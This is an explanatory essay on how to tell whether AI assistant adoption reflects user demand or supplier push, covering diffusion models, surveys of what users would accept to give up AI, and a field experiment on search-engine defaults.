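# How to Tell Whether AI Adoption Is Driven by User Demand or by Supplier Push, and Why It Matters

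## What demand pull and supply push mean, and what counts as adoption

Demand pull and supply push are two explanations for why a technology spreads. In demand pull, people adopt the technology because they value it, and would do so whatever the seller did. In supply push, people adopt it only because a supplier, platform or employer put it in front of them, bundled it with something else, or subsidised, promoted or required it. AI assistants have spread in both ways, and people disagree sharply about how much each has contributed.

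An accountant may start using the AI assistant in her spreadsheet program because a friend recommended it, because it appeared with a software update, or because her manager told the whole team to use it every week. The vendor counts her as one active user in every case. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (Rijo, 2026) reports Alphabet's announcement that the app has passed a billion monthly users, a total that combines people who started in all of these ways. Someone who thinks a billion people chose Gemini will judge Google's responsibility for the product, and its worth to the people using it, quite differently from someone who reads the total as a measure of how many phones Google's software reaches.

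### From inventors to users

Economists first used the two terms to argue about what drives invention. By the middle of the twentieth century, the usual view was that researchers discover something, engineers build on it, and products follow. The economist Jacob Schmookler, whose main book on the subject came out in 1966, thought this view left out buyers. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) sets out the reasoning: many people can invent, they respond to profit, and a bigger market offers more profit.

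Schmookler tested this on American patents for capital goods (machinery and equipment), sorted by the industry that would use them. Across up to 23 industries between 1936 and 1950, an industry's investment accounted for 85 to 92% of the variation in how many patents served it. In another sample, sorted by the industry that produced the invention, sales accounted for only about 43%. He took this to mean that a firm's stock of knowledge affects how much it invents, while buyers' demand influences which industries the inventions serve. Scherer repeated the test on 1970s patents from 443 large corporations and found a weaker link, with demand accounting for 54% of the variation in patents for capital goods and 15 to 20% for industrial materials.

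In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed studies that credited demand with driving innovation. They thought both demand and supply mattered, but found that most of the studies defined "demand factors" so loosely that the term included other kinds of causes. Human wants have no limit, so a researcher can trace almost any successful product to some want after the fact. According to *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993), Mowery and Rosenberg proposed the stricter test of a demonstrable shift in the demand curve, meaning a change in how much people would buy at each price.

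The argument was never fully settled. *The Role of Demand and Supply* (Thirtle and Ruttan, 1986) describes a Defense Department study that examined about 20 years of research behind 20 weapons systems and found that military need had prompted most of it. Later studies for the National Science Foundation covered a much longer period and found basic science far more important. Thirtle and Ruttan called the dialogue "relatively unproductive". Chidamber and Kon reviewed eight of the main studies and attributed much of the contradiction to differences in definitions and models.

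When the terms are applied to adoption, the question becomes why people use a product that already exists. The push now comes mostly from a company with something to sell rather than from science, and that company can influence demand directly. An advertising campaign that makes people want a chatbot shifts the demand curve for chatbots, so it would pass Mowery and Rosenberg's test for demand even though the advertiser caused the shift.

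The same subsidy can also be demand pull for an invention's development and a push for the person deciding whether to use the product. *To Boost Energy Innovation, Pull Technologies Into the Market*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts tax incentives for adopters as demand-pull policy because they create a market that helps an invention develop. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* (Nemet, 2009) uses the term the same way for wind power, where filings of highly cited patents fell just as government action was creating a multi-billion-dollar market.

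### Pull and push as counterfactuals

A counterfactual is what the same people would have done had some condition been different. It gives the two terms a meaning that somebody could, at least in principle, measure. Write a population's use of a tool, Y, as a function of six things:

Y = f(V, D, B, P, A, M)

V is the value that users get from the tool. The other five are conditions that a supplier or an employer controls: the default D, the bundle B, the price P, the publicity A and any mandate M. Now hold V fixed and move those five to a neutral setting, marked with a zero:

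push share = [f(V, D, B, P, A, M) − f(V, D₀, B₀, P₀, A₀, M₀)] ÷ f(V, D, B, P, A, M)

The use that survives in the neutral setting is demand pull. The five push channels, with a reasonable neutral setting for each, look like this for an AI assistant:

| Channel | What the supplier or employer does | Neutral setting |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Leaves the assistant on unless the user turns it off | Active choice: every user must pick on or off |
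| Bundle | Includes the assistant in software the user already pays for | The same software on sale with and without it, at separate prices |
| Price | Gives the assistant away, or sells it below cost | A price that covers the cost of serving the user |
| Publicity | Advertises, or prompts people inside the app | Plain information about what the tool does |
| Mandate | Requires use, or tracks it | Permission to use the tool, with no reward or penalty |

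Under this definition, the accountant's use is pull if she would have sought out the assistant within the month anyway, even if it first arrived with an update. If she went looking for it only because of a billboard, her use is push, although she will probably remember it as her own idea.

Choosing the neutral setting takes some judgement. The table uses active choice because turning the assistant off for everyone would keep out people who would like it but never get round to switching it on. Publicity has no obvious neutral level. Nobody adopts a tool they have never heard of, so every user would count as pushed if the neutral setting removed all information. Price is perhaps the most contestable. Charging nothing is a subsidy if the company is spending investors' money to win users, but not if the tool costs almost nothing to run, and outsiders rarely see the accounts that would show which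 is the case. With bundles, it matters whether the software is still sold without the AI. If it is not, which economists call tying, users can decline the AI only by giving up the software.

The channels also overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of the 100 people in an office use the assistant every week, that it is on by default, and that managers track who uses it. If the office replaced the default with an active choice but kept the tracking, 55 people would still use it. If it stopped the tracking but kept the default, 50 would. If it made both changes, only 25 would. The push share is therefore 35 out of 60, or 58%, but the losses from making each change alone, 5 and 10, add up to only 15. The total is larger because either the default or the tracking was enough to keep many of the staff using the assistant.

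A researcher who varies only one channel therefore measures a minimum for the total push, provided that none of the other channels puts people off. Adding up the results for separate channels can overstate the total. If an advertisement works only on people whose phones came with the app, removing the advertisement and not preinstalling the app lose the same users, and the sum counts them twice.

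### The S-curve

It would be convenient to read the push share off a graph of users over time. Such graphs are easy to get and tend to look alike, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. The standard account of this S-shape is a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested against data for eleven products. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, write it as

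dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F is the fraction of the market that has adopted so far, and 1 − F is the fraction that has yet to adopt. Each person in the remaining group adopts at the rate p + qF. The "coefficient of innovation", p, is the same however many others have adopted. The term qF grows with the number of existing adopters, and q is the "coefficient of imitation". When q is larger than p, new sales rise to a peak at time ln(q/p)/(p + q) and then fall, so cumulative sales follow an S-shaped curve.

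Supplier effort can be part of either term in the Bass model, so the terms' names can mislead. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) describes p as consumers who buy "on their own initiative" without influence from other buyers. That sounds like demand pull, but these consumers may still have seen advertisements. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, use the more careful name "coefficient of external influence" for p. Langrené and colleagues mention advertising under imitation, as one of the ways early use spreads to everyone else.

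Lilien and colleagues give the example of a room-temperature control unit with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and a market of 16 million units. In the first period nobody owns one yet, so sales are a tenth of the market, 1.6 million. In the second the formula gives about 2.03 million, of which 1.44 million come from the p term and 0.59 million from the q term. The 1.44 million sales did not necessarily come from people who simply wanted the unit. If housebuilders had been fitting it in new homes, and this accounted for 0.06 of the 0.1, the sales figures would be the same in every period. If the maker had raised its advertising in step with the number of units already sold, the fitted q would combine the effects of imitation and advertising, and no amount of sales data could separate them. Economists call it a failure of identification when the data fit several causes equally well.

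Bass later returned to the same problem in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables* (1994), where he, Trichy Krishnan and Dipak Jain asked why the model fit so well while ignoring price and advertising. Their general version multiplies the adoption rate by a factor x(t), which depends on the percentage changes in price and advertising from one period to the next. If price falls by the same percentage every year and advertising grows by the same percentage every year, x is constant. If that constant is 1.3, the result is an ordinary Bass curve with both coefficients 30% larger, so the coefficients include the effect of the supplier's effort without showing it separately. In *A new multivariate product growth model* (2006), Boswijk, Fok and Franses make the more general point that if adoption depends on something that moves closely with time, the plain model will fit about equally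 well without it.

Some S-curves involve no imitation. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, point out that if a price falls steadily and the most that people would pay follows a bell curve, adoption traces an S even if buyers ignore each other. They also recall Max Weber's remark about people in a street who all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain, without copying each other. Similarly, a software update that reaches every phone in the same week can lead many people to start using a feature at once without imitation.

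The spread of hybrid corn, the textbook example of an S-curve, has several explanations. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, attributed the timing of each American region's first planting partly to when seed producers entered the region, which is a supplier's decision. Sutch, in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, gives a large role to the droughts of 1934 and 1936 and to better varieties that came later.

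Van den Bulte and Lilien's own example is the antibiotic tetracycline. A famous study of 125 doctors in four Illinois cities in the 1950s had concluded that the drug spread from colleague to colleague. But Lederle, the first company to sell it, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year, on top of visits from its salesmen. When Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalyzed the data with advertising figures added to control for marketing, the effect of colleagues disappeared. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011) did find contagion in a later product after controlling for marketing. Both studies relied on data about what the sellers were doing, which the adoption curve does not contain.

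AI adoption may also still be at an early stage, and the Bass model forecasts poorly from early data. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), its forecasts missed by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a model of buyers' choices. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) reports that formal diffusion models of AI are also scarce, and cites one finding that AI adoption at an American higher-education institution outpaced classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. Adoption would be that fast if the tool were very useful, or if it arrived on everybody's computer at once.

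### From exposure to payment

"Adoption" can also mean any of five successive stages, which are exposure, trial, repeated use, keeping the tool after a free choice, and payment. Fewer kinds of push can bring a person to the later stages, so the share of adoption due to push depends on which stage a researcher counts.

Exposure requires no action from the user, because the tool appears on a screen she was already looking at. Trial means she used it on purpose at least once, which can easily happen out of curiosity or in response to a prompt. Much diffusion research stops at trial, since the basic Bass model covers only first purchases.

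Exposure is already hard to tell from trial in company figures. Meta has put its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and claims a billion monthly users for it. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, warns that outsiders can't be sure how many of these people adopted it deliberately and how many triggered it once by accident. In Epoch AI's own American polling, Meta AI lagged far behind ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that fewer people chose Meta AI than Meta's figure implies, but the evidence is weak because WhatsApp is more popular in other countries.

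Repeated use is better evidence of value than trial, and it may have different causes. Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Lee (2015), in *Social Contagion in New Product Trial and Repeat*, argue that peers influence both, though probably by different processes and through different people. The tetracycline doctors' sources of information had similarly differed by stage. When asked where they first heard of the drug, 52% named salesmen and 10% named colleagues. When asked for their last source before adopting it, 5% named salesmen and 28% named colleagues. Still, repeated use does not prove that a tool is valuable to the user. A person may use it every day because her manager counts the sessions, or because it is on by default and she has never thought about the setting.

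A person reaches the fourth rung when someone offers her a choice between keeping the tool and dropping it, with both options equally easy and no penalty for either, and she keeps it. This removes the influence of defaults and mandates, but the price can still affect her choice. Companies publish the least data on this rung because they would have to offer the choice before they could count the answers.

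Payment also rules out subsidy as the reason for use, provided that the user pays for the AI itself with her own money. A subscription to an office suite that includes an assistant does not count. Few people pay in this way. By Epoch AI's figures, ChatGPT had 35 million consumer subscribers in July 2025 and nearly 800 million weekly users by August, a ratio of a little over 4%. The free version may do everything the other users need, so their not paying doesn't show that they don't value it.

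Work use makes it harder to count who pays. In the same poll, 36% of recent AI users had used it for their jobs, but only about 18% said their employer provided a chatbot. Epoch AI infers that workers often choose to use AI on their own initiative. That seems likely, but another 18% did not know whether they had access through work. If all of them did, the share with access would match the share using AI for work.

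Seeing AI output is easily mistaken for choosing to use AI. For example, someone types a question into Google, and an AI-written answer they did not ask for appears above the links. They may read it, skim it or scroll past, so a company that counts them as an AI user is only counting their search. Brennan, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that many consumers use AI mainly because they cannot escape it, and gives these answers as an example.

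Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees demand pull in the company's search figures. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that Pichai said AI features are driving the fastest growth in search queries in five years, and that queries in AI Mode, the conversational version of the search engine, are about three times as long as ordinary ones. These figures are better evidence than a count of people who saw an AI answer, because users choose to type a query. But they don't establish demand. People may search more because the answers are good or because poor answers make them ask again. People with long questions are also the most likely to open AI Mode in the first place, which may explain the longer queries. A count of searchers who could easily remove the AI answers but kept them would be much better evidence of whether people want them.

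### Value that push creates

The definition of the push share held V, the value to the user, fixed while the other conditions changed. Sometimes V moves with them.

This happens with an experience good, a product whose quality people learn only by using it. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) models ChatGPT as one. Each time a person wants something from the internet, she chooses between ChatGPT and a search engine. She is unsure at first what ChatGPT is worth to her, and she learns from the result. Suppose the accountant would never have tried the assistant on her own, but the update installed it, she tried it, and a month later she would be annoyed to lose it. If an active choice replaced the default today, she would pick "on", so her use is pull. If it had replaced the default on the day of the update, she would never have found out what she was missing, so her use is push. Both calculations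 are correct. The later date is the right one for judging whether the tool serves her now, and the earlier date is the right one for judging who brought about her use of it.

A tool that is worth having only because other people have it is also hard to classify. Van den Bulte and Lilien give the telephone and the fax machine as examples. Suppose the accountant uses the assistant because her colleagues share their work through it. If every push channel were set to neutral for her alone, she would keep using it because her colleagues still do. But if the channels were set to neutral for the whole firm, everyone might stop, including her. In that case, an experiment that changed the settings only for scattered individuals would find almost no push, even though push accounts for all of the firm's use.

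## Asking users what AI is worth to them

Of the six terms in the push share, the value V is the hardest to observe from outside. Prices normally give some idea of value, since someone who pays $20 for a product presumably values it at $20 or more, but most people use AI assistants for free. Economists who study free products therefore ask users directly, often about how much they would have to be paid to stop using the product. The smallest payment a person would take to give up something she already has is her willingness to accept, or WTA.

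### A month without AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American AI users recruited through the survey platform Prolific whether, for a stated sum of money, they would give up ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and all similar tools for a month, starting the next morning. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 1,491 answers from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026.

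A yes or no to one price is easier to give than a valuation from scratch, but it contains little information. Someone who refuses $50 might want $51 or $5,000. To join up the answers, the researchers fitted a logit model, in which the probability of accepting an offer of p dollars is

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here α reflects how readily people accept in general, and β how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept, or e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve showing the share of users who refuse each offer, because each user counts toward that share at every dollar up to her WTA. The researchers measured this area only up to $500, their highest offer.

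The number of users comes from a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, which Bick, Blandin and Deming publish as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

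The last row is the mean times the number of users times twelve. For 2026, $124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 comes to $172.3 billion. This total is already net of subscription fees, because a subscriber who gives up AI for the month also stops paying for it and will take that into account when she answers.

The medians are less certain than the table suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues round them to $3.40 and $11.40 in the abstract, but elsewhere in the paper they put the 2025 median at $2.27. Depending on which 2025 figure is used, the median rose either more than threefold or fivefold in eight months. Nobody received an offer between $1 and $10, so both 2025 figures depend on how the model fills that gap. A smaller survey of 502 people in late 2024 gave a median of $0.52. Even so, Collis and Brynjolfsson put the total surplus for 2024 at about $97 billion, in an article quoted in Marginal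 Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

After a third wave in July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the surplus at $183 billion. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, and the growth came from new users. If the lab used the latest adoption rate of 61.8%, or about 127 million people, the mean would be about $120 a month. Perhaps the newest users value AI less than earlier ones did, or perhaps some earlier users now value it less than before. Either way, the total can rise because more people have started using AI, for whatever reason, even as the average user values it less.

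### Where the total comes from

The mean for March 2026 is almost eleven times the median, so a few people must value AI far more than most do. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how many. The logit model can also be written as the share of users who would keep AI when offered p dollars:

keep share = 1 / (1 + (p / 11.48)^b)

With b at 0.41, the area under this curve up to $500 matches the published mean. The rebuilt curve looks like this:

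| Offer for a month without AI | Users who would refuse it | Contribution to the mean since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 51% | $6 |
| $50 | 35% | $16 |
| $100 | 29% | $16 |
| $200 | 24% | $26 |
| $500 | 18% | $60 |

About half of the mean comes from the range between $200 and $500. The split by user is more uneven, with the 24% who would refuse $200 accounting for about 86% of the surplus and the half with the lowest valuations accounting for about 1%.

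The mean also depends heavily on the cap the researchers chose. On the same curve, a cap of $200 would give a mean of about $65, and a cap of $1,000 a mean of about $200. When b is below 1, the area under the curve grows without limit as the cap rises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative because some people refused even $500. But they put that group at 12%, presumably of those who received the $500 offer, while the rebuilt curve implies 18%. If the share of refusals instead falls in a straight line from 24% at $200 to 12% at $500, the mean drops to about $118, a small correction that doesn't remove the concentration at the top.

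For the minority who value AI most, the answers are good evidence of demand pull. Someone who would turn down $200 rather than give up AI for a month would surely turn it on if asked to choose between on and off, and would probably look for the tool if it had never appeared on her screen.

The other half are harder to interpret. A free tool worth $5 a month is still worth having, so a user with a WTA of $5 would click "on" if "on" and "off" were equally easy to click, and her use would be pull. But she might not bother to install the tool herself, or to switch it back on after an update had turned it off. Defaults and prompts can influence people like her the most. A low WTA therefore identifies users whom a supplier's push could have influenced, but it doesn't show that one did.

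### All tools and one tool

A survey that asks how much people would have to be paid to go without AI for a month covers every AI tool at once, while a supplier usually pushes only its own. Suppose an accountant would want $50 to go without AI for the month, but would give up just the assistant in her spreadsheet for $2, because a free chatbot in her browser does the same job. The survey would record $50, although the vendor that installed the assistant added only $2 of value for her.

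Several findings suggest that many users are in her position. People in the 2026 sample used an average of 2.6 AI products. After accounting for how often people used AI and for what, the researchers found that those who used more products did not value access significantly more. If each tool did something the others couldn't, someone who used four should value access more than someone who used one. Valuations also did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say only that the results possibly hint at substitutability. That caution seems right, because a survey of this size could miss a modest difference.

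Purchase data suggest the same thing. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and estimated that people have much weaker preferences for particular providers than for AI overall. Depending on the provider, only 20 to 45% of paying customers were still customers a year later. Because these people chose to pay, they may shop around more than people who use whatever AI came with their phones.

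Being first may still give a supplier an advantage. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) collected 388 responses, mostly through technology forums. Over 80% of these keen users had two or more chatbots, yet people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. Awan and colleagues attribute this to habit and default effects, but people who started elsewhere may have had different tastes to begin with. If habit is the explanation, a company that gets its assistant onto a phone first partly creates the preference that later surveys measure.

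The wording of the offer leaves some doubt about what people thought they were giving up. The main text of *What is Generative AI Worth?* uses the phrase "all AI tools", but the questionnaire in the appendix uses "any AI tool". A respondent who took "any" to mean one tool of her choice would have accepted a small sum, so some of the low valuations may be for a single replaceable tool.

WTA can also include some of the push to use AI. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation, with a median $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. Using AI for work added $9.10. Part of that must reflect time saved, but a worker whose manager checks who uses the assistant would also want compensation for the trouble she would get into without it. A habitual user might also demand payment to stop, even if the tool does her no good.

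### Being paid to stop and paying to continue

Surveys can also ask for willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would pay to have the product. In textbook theory, the two questions should produce about the same answer, but for free digital services the answers differ widely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked one group of Facebook users what they would pay per month to use it and another group what they would need to be paid to stop. The median answers were $1 and $59. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) reports medians of $5 and $98.50 from a larger, nationally representative survey. In many experiments with other goods, the second figure is only about twice the first.

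Sunstein suggests several reasons for the gap. People value something more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. Some of those who said they would pay nothing (46% in the first survey) may have been protesting against being charged for something that had always been free. A question about paying also reminds people what else they could buy, which a question about compensation may not do. And some people may use Facebook a lot but consider it a waste of time.

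The endowment effect makes it harder to separate user demand from supplier push. Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose WTA because it is the standard measure of what people would lose by giving up something they already have. But when a supplier turns a tool on by default, people have it without choosing it. If having the tool makes them value it more, the supplier has created some of the value that WTA measures. WTP is closer to what people would have paid to get the tool, although protest answers can make it far too low.

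Researchers also cannot use a fixed ratio to convert between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP). Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, used real payments in a representative survey of 3,000 American adults and found that a person's WTA and WTP for a lottery were at best slightly correlated. Lotteries differ from chatbots, but if the same holds for AI, the people who would demand the most to give it up may not be the ones who would pay the most to have it.

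Nobody in the AI survey received any money or lost access to anything, so respondents gave up nothing by refusing a hypothetical $500. For Facebook, at least, real offers produced similar answers. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, whose experiment Sunstein describes, paid some users to leave the platform for four weeks. The median WTA in their sample was $100, compared with $99 among current users in Sunstein's unpaid survey. After the month away, those who had left asked for about $86 to stay off for another month. Perhaps they had overestimated how much they would miss it, though they still wanted a substantial sum. Some social media users would prefer that nobody around them had it, but offers made to one person at a time cannot reveal that preference.

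Researchers can also give questions about paying real consequences. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. The experimenters then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who bid at least the cost of providing it could buy access at that cost, and anyone who bid less got nothing and paid nothing. Because a bid could not change the cost, participants did best to bid exactly what access was worth to them. If access was worth £3 to someone, a bid of £1 would lose her a bargain if the cost was £2, and a bid of £5 would make her overpay if the cost was £4.

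Card data also record real choices, and they show that few people pay for AI. Egan and colleagues found that 2.9% of American consumers were paying one of four large AI providers in April 2026. *Not quite mAInstream* (Bowley and Wadford, 2026) found about 3% among Bank of America households. In the WTA survey, 25.5% of respondents said they had a paid subscription. If that held for all users, about 14% of working-age adults would be subscribers, roughly five times the share in the card data. Some of the difference arises because respondents could count a plan their employer paid for. The rest suggests that the survey attracted unusually keen users, in which case the mean WTA is probably too high for users in general.

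Users can value AI highly even if few of them subscribe, because free versions exist. On the rebuilt curve, 44% of users would refuse $20 to go without AI for a month, but they don't have to pay $20 to keep using it.

Surveys about phones come closer to measuring how much people value AI that a supplier has built into another product, and they show little enthusiasm. EMARKETER's *Interest in on-device AI continues to decline, consumers aren’t willing to pay* reports a 2025 survey for the technology site CNET in which 3% of smartphone owners would pay extra for AI features and 11% would upgrade their phone for them. A year later, 12% would upgrade, according to MacRumors' *Few Smartphone Owners Care About Foldables or AI, Survey Suggests* (2026). Over the same year, the share of working-age Americans using generative AI rose from 52% to 62%. Many people evidently started using AI without becoming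 more interested in having it built into their phone, perhaps because any phone can already run a free chatbot.

These answers vary widely with the question and the country. EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* reports another American survey, in which 71% of adults would not pay extra for an AI assistant and 31% would drop a product whose assistant they couldn't turn off. In Germany, a third of respondents told the industry association Bitkom that they would pay more for better AI functions, according to osna.fm's *AI Becomes Everyday on German Smartphones*. Refusing a hypothetical surcharge may again be a protest. The 31% are more interesting because they object to losing the choice rather than to the price.

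### Counting the users

The surplus estimate also depends on the number of users, and each percentage point of adoption adds about $3 billion to the 2026 total. Bick and colleagues ask people with jobs whether they use generative AI for work and whether they use it outside work, and ask everyone else whether they use it. Anyone who answers yes to at least one question counts as a user. The share of people counted as users rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

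People who say they use AI may use it very little. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports from the same survey that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but that most of the people who do a given task use AI for it in fewer than 3% of job tasks. Survey totals also depend on the question. Illingworth's *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 49% of American adults had ever used a chatbot. Pew's figure may be lower only because it includes people over 64 and leaves out AI tools that are not chatbots. It is also unclear how many people think of the AI answer above their search results, or the assistant in their word processor, when someone asks if they use AI.

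Some people may not want to admit that they use AI. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2025) asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Since the students are one another's peers, the two figures should roughly match. When the researchers asked other students to explain the gap, those students mostly mentioned shame and the fear of looking incompetent, according to the UChicago Data Science Institute's *Are students hiding their AI use?*.

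Shame probably explains part of the gap, but the true figure may be below 90% because, as KQED points out, the students may also have overestimated how much their peers use AI. If every student knows a few heavy users and assumes those users are typical, the same gap would appear even if nobody lied. Changing how the question is asked may not settle the matter, since *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of social desirability bias, warns that methods for reducing the bias can confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

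At work, the bias may be in the opposite direction. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggests that employees whose bosses want them to use AI might exaggerate how much they do, and Imas agrees that the setting matters. *Mind the Gap* (2026), by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, finds that adoption in Europe and the United States is closely linked to whether firms encourage it. Encouragement may well lead people to use AI more, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate their use, and a survey alone records both real and exaggerated use as adoption.

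## Changing the default in a field experiment

Workers can report in a survey that they use an AI assistant and what they would want in return for giving it up, but they can't reliably say what they would have done if the vendor had left it switched off. A researcher can find out by changing the default for a randomly chosen group and leaving it alone for the rest. The most informative experiment of this kind is about web search.

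Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches and spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. Critics attribute its success to those defaults, while Google attributes it to quality and says that competition is "only a click away". *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations on American desktop computers, where Google and Microsoft's Bing together account for 93% of searches. Google is the default in the Chrome browser and Bing in Microsoft's Edge.

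### Why people stay with a default

Someone may keep the default search engine because she likes it best, but Allcott and colleagues allow for three other reasons. Changing the setting takes some effort (a switching cost). She may never think about the setting, even if she would strongly prefer the other engine (inattention). Or she may believe the other engine is worse than it is because she has never used it (misperception).

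In their model, a person chooses between two engines in every two-week period. What she expects to get from an engine is

u = ηp + ζ̃ + χ

Here p is any payment for using the engine, η is how much she responds to money, ζ̃ is the quality she believes the engine has, and χ is her personal taste for it. She knows how good her default is, but she may be wrong about the alternative until she has used it for one period. If she is paying attention and nobody is paying her, she moves to the alternative when

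Δζ̃ + Δχ − σ(1 − δ) > 0

The symbol Δ means the alternative minus the default, so Δζ̃ is the difference in quality as she sees it. She incurs the switching cost σ once but benefits in every later period, so the model spreads σ out by multiplying it by 1 − δ, where δ is the weight she gives to the next period relative to the current one.

A fraction φ of people never pay attention, and they keep the default for good. Everyone else notices the choice in any given period with probability π, which affects how soon they move but not where they end up. In the long run, the alternative's market share is

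s = (1 − φ) × S(Δζ̃ − σ(1 − δ))

where S(x) is the share of people whose personal taste for the default is weaker than x. Bing's share among Chrome users could be small because Bing really is worse, because people wrongly think so, because switching is a nuisance, or because few people ever consider it. A market share fits all four explanations, just as an adoption curve fits several causes.

### The groups

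In March and April 2024, the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover the 1,461 people who searched often enough, had one clear main search engine, and kept the extension for two months. Of these, 1,396 started as Google users and had been randomly assigned to one of four groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | People | What the group helps to measure |
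|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | 52 | Behavior without any intervention |
| Active choice | Asked which default they wanted and guided them through setting it | 149 | The quality difference as people see it (Δζ̃) |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked for an active choice | 1,059 | The response to money (η) and learning about Bing |
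| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then gave no further instructions | 136 | Attention (π) and persistent inattention (φ) |

The other 65 people started as Bing users. About half of them made an active choice, and the rest were offered $10 to use Google.

When people had to choose a search engine and had help with the settings, only 1.2% of Google users moved to Bing, and nearly all the others still wanted Google. Among Bing users, 14% moved to Google. Inertia seems to explain a larger share of Bing's users than of Google's, although the 14% represents only a handful of people.

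Paying people to try Bing had a much larger effect. When offered $10 to use it for two weeks, 58% of Google users switched. The researchers then asked the switchers to choose again without payment, and 33% stayed with Bing. Two months after the experiment began, Bing's share of searches was 22% in the switch-bonus group, including people who had refused the money, and 2.5% in the active-choice group. Both groups had made a free choice with the same guidance, so experience with Bing is the most likely cause of the difference.

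People who accepted the $10 also came to rate Bing more favorably. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), their average rating rose by 0.53 from −1.43. In an exit survey, 66% of those who had stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, 57% said they had got used to it, and only 5% said they had always wanted to use it.

In the default-change group, 81% accepted $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody asked them to choose again afterward. Bing's share of searches among them fell from 100% to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked a sample of those still using Bing why they had stayed, 38% said they wanted to, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort. Their search records alone would not have shown which of them preferred Bing.

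### From market shares to causes

The published shares are enough to reproduce the estimate of inattention roughly. In the default-change group as a whole, including people who had refused the offer, Bing had 73% of searches during the two paid days and eventually settled at 40%. In the switch-bonus group, where people had made a deliberate choice after trying Bing, it had 22%. Suppose that a fraction φ of people stayed wherever the payment had put them, and that everyone else ended up choosing as the switch-bonus group did. Then

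0.40 = φ × 0.73 + (1 − φ) × 0.22

which makes φ about 0.35. Allcott and colleagues, who fitted the whole model to all the groups at once, estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, with a 95% confidence interval from 20 to 41%.

The speed of the decline gives π. Bing's share in this group fell by 23 points in the first week and by 6 in the second, about a quarter as much. This would happen if, each week, about three-quarters of the people who were going to reconsider but hadn't yet did so, or about 93% over two weeks. The full estimate is 82%, but it is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 38 to 97%.

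The estimate of the switching cost comes mainly from comparing the active-choice group with the control group. Guidance removed most of the effort of changing the setting, and hardly anyone switched, so effort can't have been holding many people back. The estimate is 0.4 cents per two weeks, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Inattention has little effect on this comparison because it only holds back people who would like to switch, and few Google users wanted Bing. To detect inattention, the researchers had to put many people on an engine they didn't want and see how many stayed.

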